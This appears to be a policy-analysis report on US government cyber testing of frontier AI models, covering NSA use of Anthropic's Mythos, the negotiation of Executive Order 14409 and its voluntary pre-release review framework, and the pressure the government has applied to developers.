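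The phrase "all the models" also covered more than the new review programme. The White House had told developers earlier in August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which the NSA can download like anyone else. The NSA can also buy other models after their release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, came out in July and were available to federal customers in August. The NSA needs a developer's cooperation to get a closed model before it goes on sale, and Kosiba's remarks did not establish that it had received such a model through the programme.

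Little is public about the results of classified tests. According to The Next Web (2026), Mythos quickly found weaknesses in hard targets during a controlled test. That is a narrower claim than the report that Mythos could breach classified American systems, which sounded like an attack from outside. Senator Mark Warner cited the test to argue for mandatory evaluation before release. Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found, and the agencies have said little on the record. The episode suggests that the government has tried a frontier model on its own classified systems, but without the details, outsiders cannot compare the result with AISI's.

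### What the testing costs

In September, the Washington Sun reportedly put the cost of the NSA's testing at billions of dollars this year, mostly for computing power. The article relied on unnamed sources, and the figure is unconfirmed. It is also surprisingly high, since a billion dollars would pay for almost six million attempts at the median price of AISI's successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

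Such a sum probably includes the purchase of hardware. A company can rent computing time by the hour, but an agency that wants to run a model on a top-secret network needs chips inside its own secure buildings and must pay for them even when they are idle. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials in a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May. Officials and members of Congress feared that a chip shortage was making the agencies fall behind in testing and deploying new models.

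The $9 billion is better supported than the September figure, but it is not a budget for testing. The CIA and the NSA both need the chips, and the machines that test models can also help analysts search intercepted messages. Counting the whole purchase as testing would give a figure in the billions, while counting only the hours spent on tests would probably give a far smaller one. It is hard to interpret the figure from the Washington Sun's sources without knowing which method they used.

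The New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The Next Web attributes her decision to a shortage of chips for running frontier models on classified networks.

### How the NSA has used Mythos

The NSA needed that permission because the Pentagon, its parent department, was in a dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to drop its bans on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Nguyen. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

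Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos anyway, according to George Washington University's *The NSA's Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026). The agency first scanned its own systems for weaknesses, then tested the model on Microsoft's software and compared it with its other tools. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency in early trials. Testing Microsoft's software fits the agency's job of protecting military networks, since so many of them run on Microsoft products.

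By June, the Financial Times had reported that the NSA was beginning to explore Mythos for offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The TechRepublic article adds that it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in a live operation. Other outlets were less careful to distinguish exploration from use. Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using the model "for hacking". *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers are embedded in the agency.

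A New York Times report in August fits the cautious version better. Current and former officials told the paper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness in a foreign network is preparation for breaking in. All of these accounts depend on unnamed people. Together, they make a good case that the NSA has used Mythos for defence and has at least studied it for attack, but they do not show that it has used the model in an actual intrusion.

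The NSA can also lose access to a model it relies on. Parts of the agency temporarily could not use Mythos 5, a later version, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

The NSA's cybersecurity chief said in September that AI tools could speed up analysis that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). Kosiba said in August that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of models complied with the law.

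### Attacker and defender in one agency

The NSA calls itself "the world leader in making and breaking codes". These two jobs have always conflicted, and a model that finds software flaws makes the conflict worse.

Suppose Mythos finds a new flaw in Windows. American military laptops run Windows, so the NSA's defenders want Microsoft to know at once. A foreign ministry also runs Windows, and the NSA's intelligence collectors want to use the flaw to read the ministry's files before anyone fixes it. These goals conflict because Microsoft's patch will protect the ministry as well as the laptops. US agencies settle such cases through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The conflict is much older than AI, but Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and an agency with a similar model could face this choice far more often.

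A good argument for keeping the NSA's foreign intelligence and cybersecurity missions in one agency is that people who break into foreign networks know which steps of an attack are difficult. They can tell whether a model has done something new or merely something tedious, while a tester with no offensive experience might miss the most important result. The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate draws on the agency's foreign intelligence and its analysis of vulnerabilities, and the Super Intelligence Security Center promises to bring "a hacker mindset to defense".

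The NSA also has its own interest in the test results. A model that scores very highly is both a danger to American networks and a tool the agency would like to have. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can get such a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners who would use it to fix flaws. During that time, the NSA could in principle find flaws that the partners have had no chance to fix. This concern is about incentives, and outsiders cannot check it against what the NSA does because the tests and their results are secret.

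Developers have their own reasons to be wary, because the NSA may help guard a company's data centre, examine its next model and buy its current one at the same time. A company might reasonably tell a security adviser about a weakness that it would rather not mention to a customer, and even less to an examiner. The June memorandum calls for agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry where practicable, but it does not require the NSA to keep these roles separate.

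When the Biden administration ordered a plan for classified tests of whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, it asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". It attached no such condition to the NSA's cyber tests. The difference makes some sense, since treaties forbid the United States to develop biological and chemical weapons, while the NSA may lawfully hack foreign governments. But it also left the cyber tests without the safeguard, even though the NSA, unlike the testers in the other two fields, might want to use what it found.

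## How the June 2026 executive order was negotiated

The White House took eight weeks to produce the order that gives the NSA Director authority to decide which models need special handling. Trump backed out of signing one version on 21 May and signed a nearly identical one twelve days later. Both texts are public, and a few of the people involved have spoken on the record. Most other details of the negotiation come from unnamed officials and industry representatives, some of whom had a stake in the outcome.

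### Bessent, the banks and Cairncross

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Banks were worried about the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all its traffic if it failed. Warnings about these payment systems led Bessent to take a bigger part in AI policy, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

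Bessent wanted faster action but did not ask for strict regulation. In a television interview on 14 May, he said that the government did not want to "stifle innovation" and that keeping America's lead over China was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was chosen to coordinate the response because Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, trusted him, current and former officials told Politico. From late April, his office met with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which told it what wording they could not accept. The office's lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements first, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

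Bessent and Cairncross soon disagreed about which of them was responsible for what, according to a senior White House official and two other people cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Bessent also complained that Cairncross was too slow, according to a slightly different group of four people cited there. The article does not name any of them.

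In mid-May, four current officials and five industry representatives told Politico that Cairncross lacked urgency and expertise. One official said Cairncross and his staff were "a little bit over their head". The critics said his office sent companies a list of questions before some meetings, including "What is the most effective role for the government?" They also said he introduced some of the meetings and then left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, to run them. Like Cairncross, Smith had no background in technology or cyber policy. Three officials said his office tried to rush a draft order through before several agencies were comfortable with it, and that the agencies' resistance effectively stopped it.

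The critics accused Cairncross of being too slow and too hasty, and both could be true if his office started late and then hurried. Politico does not identify the officials' agencies, so readers cannot tell whether the officials were neutral observers or wanted control of the policy themselves.

Cairncross had defenders too. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said he was doing "excellent work". A former national security official said that top White House priorities went through Cairncross's office "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much". His two predecessors had spent decades in intelligence work but at times struggled for influence, because President Biden relied on the National Security Council's cyber team. Frazier notes that one of them, Chris Inglis, had endorsed Cairncross's nomination.

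Several of Politico's sources also acknowledged that Cairncross had little help. The administration had cut CISA's workforce, CISA had no Senate-confirmed leader, and few people on the National Security Council staff still worked on cyber policy. But Cairncross, who had a budget for 85 people, reportedly employed only about three dozen.

### Commerce or the intelligence agencies?

Officials also disagreed about who should test the models. Uren (2026) reports in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Cairncross's office proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department objected because it already had CAISI. One person described the dispute as a "knife fight" to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

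CAISI had announced on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release, but it deleted the announcement a few days later. People who spoke to Gold for *‘It feels like early COVID’* said the White House had asked for the deletion on the grounds that the announcement would conflict with the planned order.

The administration had also not settled how strict the testing should be. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". This sounded like licensing, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Wiles and others quickly played down the suggestion, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

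The NSA's own position that spring is unclear. When reporters asked about its role in the order, it referred them to the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026). A Washington Post source quoted in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) said some people in the intelligence community wanted mandatory testing, but did not say whether they worked at the NSA. The deputy director's statement that the NSA wanted access to all the models came in August, so it is weak evidence of the agency's position in May.

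Reports about the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, do little to clarify the NSA's own position. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* describes the Pentagon as taking a back seat in the drafting, with Undersecretary Emil Michael mainly interested in getting early access to models. But TechCentral.ie's summary of Politico's reporting places Michael and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth among those who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. They may have wanted both early access and tighter restrictions.

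Cairncross's office supported giving the work to intelligence agencies, and the industry apparently did too. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites one person who said industry officials wanted the intelligence community to lead the reviews. The companies may have preferred an examiner that had no power to regulate them and would keep the results secret, though the article does not give their reasons. By 19 May, a summary that industry officials had seen gave the NSA the final say on which models the order covered. Neither the May draft nor the signed order includes the proposed centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but an intelligence agency still got to decide which models were covered.

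### The cancelled signing

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI and crypto czar and still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. In mid-May he said on television that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that America should "harden our systems" in the meantime. That week's *AI executive action stalled by infighting* quotes him as saying that what American laboratories did was not the real issue.

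Cairncross, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios and the White House staff secretary Will Scharf briefed Sacks on the order in the days before the planned signing. Sacks told them he could live with it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. He began raising objections on the night of Wednesday 20 May. The next morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues.

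The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews before release would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. The first argument weakens the second, because if companies were already letting the government test their models before release, a voluntary system under the order would slow them only if it took more time than they already gave.

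The draft asked for a long period of access to each model, up to 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that participating laboratories would release their models later than others. They also cite the release of six models in a recent three-month period, which could have left the testers with a queue. According to an industry source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), another worry was whether a company sharing a model with the US government for 90 days could also give it to allied countries for their own safety tests.

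The fear of a later mandate is harder to dismiss. The draft contained a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing, but a president can sign another order. Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that cancelling the order would not keep the government out, because officials would still get access to models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. That seems right, since the NSA and CAISI both had Mythos in April without any order.

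Accounts differ on who besides Sacks changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also helped persuade him. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

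OpenAI supported the order's outline, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had spoken publicly in favour of working with the government on safe deployment. According to The Daily Beast, a White House official claimed that the AI companies had all agreed to abide by the voluntary system. The companies' main objection seems to have been to the 90-day period. Industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models so early.

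### What changed before 2 June

WIRED reported that after the cancellation, Wiles led a group of officials, including Bessent and Cairncross, who wanted to revive the order. Sacks opposed them. Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole May draft, so anyone can compare it with the White House text. Apart from minor wording, there are two differences:

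- The draft let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The signed order reduced this to up to 30 days.
- The draft required the agencies designing the tests and the voluntary framework to consult the director of NIST. The signed order requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST.

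The second change is small. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so Secretary Howard Lutnick could probably have made his views known anyway. Neither text requires the NSA Director to consult him or NIST before deciding whether a model is covered.

Accounts of the changes from people involved do not match the texts. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and an agreement to cover only advanced models. In another account in the same article, Sacks and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against licensing. Only the 30-day limit was new, because the May draft already had the rest, including the licensing clause word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier, but if so, he already had most of what he wanted when he called Trump on 21 May.

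Bessent's account is also wrong. He told the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June that the only change was to shorten the deadline for setting up the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The leaked draft and the final order both give 30 days for that, so he probably confused it with the access period. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that the order was "watered-down" and that he had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary". The leaked draft was entirely voluntary, so Warner may have seen an earlier one.

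CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the* treats the result as a victory for the accelerationists, who want AI developed with as few restraints as possible. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway", according to BGR (2026). The two assessments use different baselines. The accelerationists did well compared with the talk of drug-style approval in early May, but they gained only 60 days compared with the draft that Trump refused to sign.

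### How much influence did Cairncross have?

Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the drafting, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, and WIRED's sources said he worked with Bessent to save the order. He and Bessent seem to have disagreed mostly about speed and about who was in charge. Frazier infers from the reporting that Cairncross opposed a more aggressive response, but that conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports.

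Bessent fared better in the second disagreement. Both texts put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and list it first among the agencies designing the tests and the framework. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended the Treasury's lead on the clearinghouse by saying that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported on 20 May that Cairncross's office would get 60 days to develop a cybersecurity framework, but the leaked draft gave the 60-day job to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Either Mitchell's sources were mistaken or Cairncross's office lost the work late in the drafting.

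Cairncross had no warning of the cancellation, but neither did Bessent, who ran a large department and had pressed for the order for weeks. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence about Cairncross than it seems, because a bigger staff or more legal authority would not have stopped Trump from taking Sacks's call.

It is also unclear how many independent sources there are. Politico's reporters relied heavily on unnamed White House and administration officials, and the same few people may have spoken for several articles. No published memo or email shows what Cairncross advised. CyberScoop (2026) reports that he said at the Black Hat conference in August that the order tried to balance responsible use and security without being regulatory. He could have said this whether he had shaped the order or was defending a compromise others had made.

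## How a model is designated and reviewed before release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out the review in fewer than 400 words and leaves the practical details to a "voluntary framework". Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House has kept it private. Almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who attended a briefing on it or heard about one.

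### The text of Section 3

The section gives the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build the secret tests and design the framework. The Treasury acts directly, while the Department of War acts through the NSA Director and Homeland Security through the head of CISA, so in practice those two agencies do the work. All three must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST).

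Clause (a) of the White House text requires the departments to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley presumes that "maintain" allows the process to change as frontier models advance. The tests will certainly need updating, given how quickly models beat AISI's Zero Energy network. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing its own model's results.

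The clause then says that the NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. The wording is loose, because the threshold is the only thing the previous sentence requires anyone to determine. Cooley and Defense One both read the phrase as meaning the decision on each model, and the rest of the section makes little sense otherwise. If the phrase also covers the threshold, the NSA Director can overrule the Treasury and CISA on where to set it.

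| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director; science adviser; Commerce through NIST | The three leads jointly, or arguably the NSA Director for the threshold |
| Determine whether a model is covered | NSA Director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; head of CISA; others from the Department of War as appropriate | NSA Director |
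| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA, working with developers | Same officials as for the benchmark | The three leads jointly |
| Give the government early access | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| Choose trusted partners | Developer and government together | Nobody named | The order does not say |
| Release the model | Developer | Nobody | Developer |

Under the order, the NSA Director decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore covered. The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and a War Department representative are entitled to give their views first, but the NSA Director does not have to follow them or explain why not. If all four think a model is above the threshold and the NSA Director thinks it is below, the model is not covered.

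The Treasury helps to design the test but has no formal part in applying it, and neither do Commerce and NIST. Summaries can obscure this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists leaders and consulted officials together in a single bracket for each task, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a joint decision.

Under clause (b), the framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It should also let the developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", with suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose those partners.

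Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to Just Security, the administration gave up little by including this clause, since a permit system would have had no plausible basis in statute and courts would have blocked it.

Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot use the order as grounds to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers have "limited ability to challenge" a determination anyway, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

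### What the framework reportedly adds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff presented the finished framework to companies in meetings on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings said it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk" (Axios, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026).

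The order instead has a single criterion, cyber capability above a secret threshold. A model could cross that threshold without being state of the art, for example if a rival had just released something better. The order would cover that model, but the framework as described might not. Axios' sources thought the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more useful than those from an early one, but the company then has little time to fix any problems found during the review.

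During the 30 days, models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) tentatively takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a big change, because companies use unreleased models internally, which earlier proposals for governing AI often ignored. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. But Axios does not say whose employees would be limited. The order's language on insider risk is about protecting the developer's property while the government has access to it, so the limits could equally apply to officials.

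Administration officials from more than one office would take part in the review. Their involvement presumably does not affect the determination, which the order assigns to the NSA Director.

### From first contact to release

The process starts when a developer approaches the government, though the order does not specify which office. The NSA then has to run the model on the classified benchmark.

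Clause (b) provides for access to *covered* models, but the NSA cannot know whether a model is covered until it has tested the model. The order does not specify how the agency gets the model for this first test or how long the test may take. As written, the protections for confidentiality and intellectual property also apply only to the later access. The framework may address these points.

A developer might also go through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. NIST (2026) says that its agreements with companies support testing in classified environments, that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had access to Mythos in April, which the law firm Ropes & Gray overlooks in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with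 evaluating frontier models before deployment.

If the NSA Director determines that the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Many reports misstated when this period ends. Breaking Defense (2026) described early access for 30 days "prior to publication", and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* described tests lasting up to 30 days before "wider release". Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) was less accurate still, describing the 30 days as the time companies have to submit their models before public release.

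The 30-day period in the order ends at the planned release to trusted partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the developer chooses how long it lasts before the public release. The government can therefore have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public gets it.

### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, has a closed model called Heron that is almost ready for release.

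- **11 January 2027:** Larkfield asks the government whether Heron is covered.
- **22 January:** The NSA has finished its tests. The NSA Director consults the other officials and determines that Heron is covered.
- **25 January:** Larkfield gives the government access. Over the next few weeks the company and officials agree on 40 trusted partners, including banks, power companies and maintainers of widely used software.
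- **24 February:** The 30 days are up. The partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
- **24 March:** Larkfield releases Heron to the public.

By the public release, the government has had access for 58 days, in addition to the initial tests. If the 30 days ran up to the public release, as many reports said, the government's access would have started on 22 February, only two days before the partners' access began.

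Larkfield could decline at any stage. If it never approaches the government, the NSA has no unreleased model to test, though it can buy access after 24 March like any other customer. The NSA Director could still determine then that Heron is covered, since clause (a) does not require the developer's consent, but it would be too late for early access or a head start for partners. Larkfield could also accept the determination and refuse access, or give the government ten days instead of 30. The order sets no penalty for any of these choices, although a company might hesitate to make them after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

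Suppose the NSA found Heron slightly below the threshold on 22 January, and Larkfield spent February training it further on programming. The new version might be above the threshold. Section 3 does not say that a determination expires or that a developer must resubmit a changed model. Testing nearly finished versions makes this less likely to matter, but does not help with updates after release. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone builds better hacking tools for it to use. The obvious remedy is for each determination to apply to one version and lapse after a substantial change. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework does this.

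Finally, if Larkfield intended to publish Heron's parameters, the framework would reportedly not apply to Heron, however well it scored. Larkfield could publish on 12 January, and nobody could recall the model once people had downloaded it.

### Why leave out open-weight models?

The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed. The exclusion comes from the framework, which also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios.

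The White House does not seem to have published a reason for the exclusion. The reason is probably much the same as the ones it has given for wanting more American open models. On 4 August, the day of the briefings, Cairncross told the Black Hat conference that open source was "vital" and that he wanted American open source to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He said it helped startups and developers who might otherwise lack access to the most advanced systems. The administration has also argued that open models lower costs, support academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside company. Nextgov reports that the administration's AI Action Plan called leading American open models strategically valuable because the world might adopt them as standards. Chinese developers already offer cheap and capable open models, so an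 administration with these aims would not want to slow down the American ones.

Nolan objects that the exclusion leaves out the models Washington worries about most, open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. That is true, but including open models would hardly help, because these companies are very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the NSA can download their models once they are released.

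American open-weight models are a better reason to object. The government could ask to see them before release, when a review would be most useful because nobody can withdraw a published model. There is also no technical obstacle to giving trusted partners an early copy. The best reply is that open models trail the frontier, so by the time one becomes dangerous, defenders have had months with closed models of similar ability. But AISI's later tests found that the gap had narrowed, and the reply also depends on defenders having used those months well.

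OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, to create "an equal playing field", according to a source in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Both companies make their money mainly from closed models and would benefit if their open competitors faced the same delays, though the request could still be justified.

Some developers of open models may not welcome the exclusion either. Avoiding a review could help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and some do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Letting them opt in would address these concerns with little downside, since the programme is already voluntary.

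### Choosing the trusted partners

The order says that developers and the government will "collaborate" to select the partners. It does not define "trusted partner", set a number or say what happens if the two sides disagree. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 separately tells CISA to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get covered models where appropriate.

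It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply when reporters asked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 13 October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still listed sharing with foreign governments as an unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The answer could matter a great deal to AISI, which tests American models for the British government.

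Conner also worries about favouritism. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, but the order does not require officials to publish the list of partners or explain their choices, so outsiders would struggle to detect even much milder cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes published criteria for choosing partners. This seems an easy improvement, because an attacker would learn nothing about the NSA's tests from the criteria for choosing a hospital or a bank.

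The government may already have taken more control than "collaborate" suggests. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Quartz (2026) adds that a new programme called Gold Eagle would make these decisions, and that CNBC relied on one person familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", but this does not quite deny the report, because approving a list of partners is different from approving a release.

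### The programme in operation

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case, though it came before the framework was ready. Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science office, asked OpenAI to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies instead of the public. CAISI tested it while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July the administration agreed to a wide release, and OpenAI released the model the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

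This differed from the procedure in Section 3 because the partners had the model while the government was still testing it, and because the reported tester was CAISI, not the NSA. The order entitles Cairncross's office only to be consulted on whether a model is covered, but the office helped delay a major product by about two weeks. At least in June, he evidently had more influence than his formal role gave him.

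Accounts differ on who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. But according to Quartz, Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more reliable, since he had less reason to be diplomatic with his own staff.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a larger group, made up of more than 100 companies and institutions listed in an annex to the department's letter. The letter relaxed export controls, so this number is not a count of trusted partners under Section 3. The letter also uses "Covered Models" to mean Anthropic's restricted models, which does not imply that the NSA Director had designated them.

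Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports.

Between them, Forlini and Nolan report that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended the August briefings. Nolan writes that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. This is the best evidence of who takes part, but it does not show that any of them has since submitted a model under the framework. At the end of August, Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully operational, and neither the NSA nor the White House appears to have named a model that the NSA Director has designated. The number of partners with access through Section 3 is unknown. As of mid-October, the White House had not published the framework.

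## How voluntary the review is in practice

The order's clause against licensing and preclearance applies only to Section 3. Section 5 leaves intact every power that other laws already give to departments and agencies, so any department that could put pressure on an AI developer before the order could still do so afterwards. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, and the company took its two strongest models offline.

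### Powers outside the order

| Means of pressure | Legal power | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Agencies choose their suppliers and negotiate terms | Agency heads, under the president's direction | In February 2026 Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | For military systems, the Secretary of War | Hegseth used both against Anthropic; one designation survives |
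| Defense Production Act | Can compel a company to supply what national defence needs | The president, who can delegate it | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Commerce Department | In force against two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June |
| Good relations | None | Any office the developer deals with | OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request |

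The NSA and the National Cyber Director have none of the legal powers in the table. To get a developer to do something, either of them has to persuade the developer or persuade another official to act.

Losing government contracts is, by itself, a weak threat to the largest developers. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and investors valued the company at $965 billion this spring. The government can do far more damage by telling a developer's other customers not to do business with it, as Hegseth tried to do.

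### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance began in autumn 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military use of its Claude models. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats are inconsistent, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

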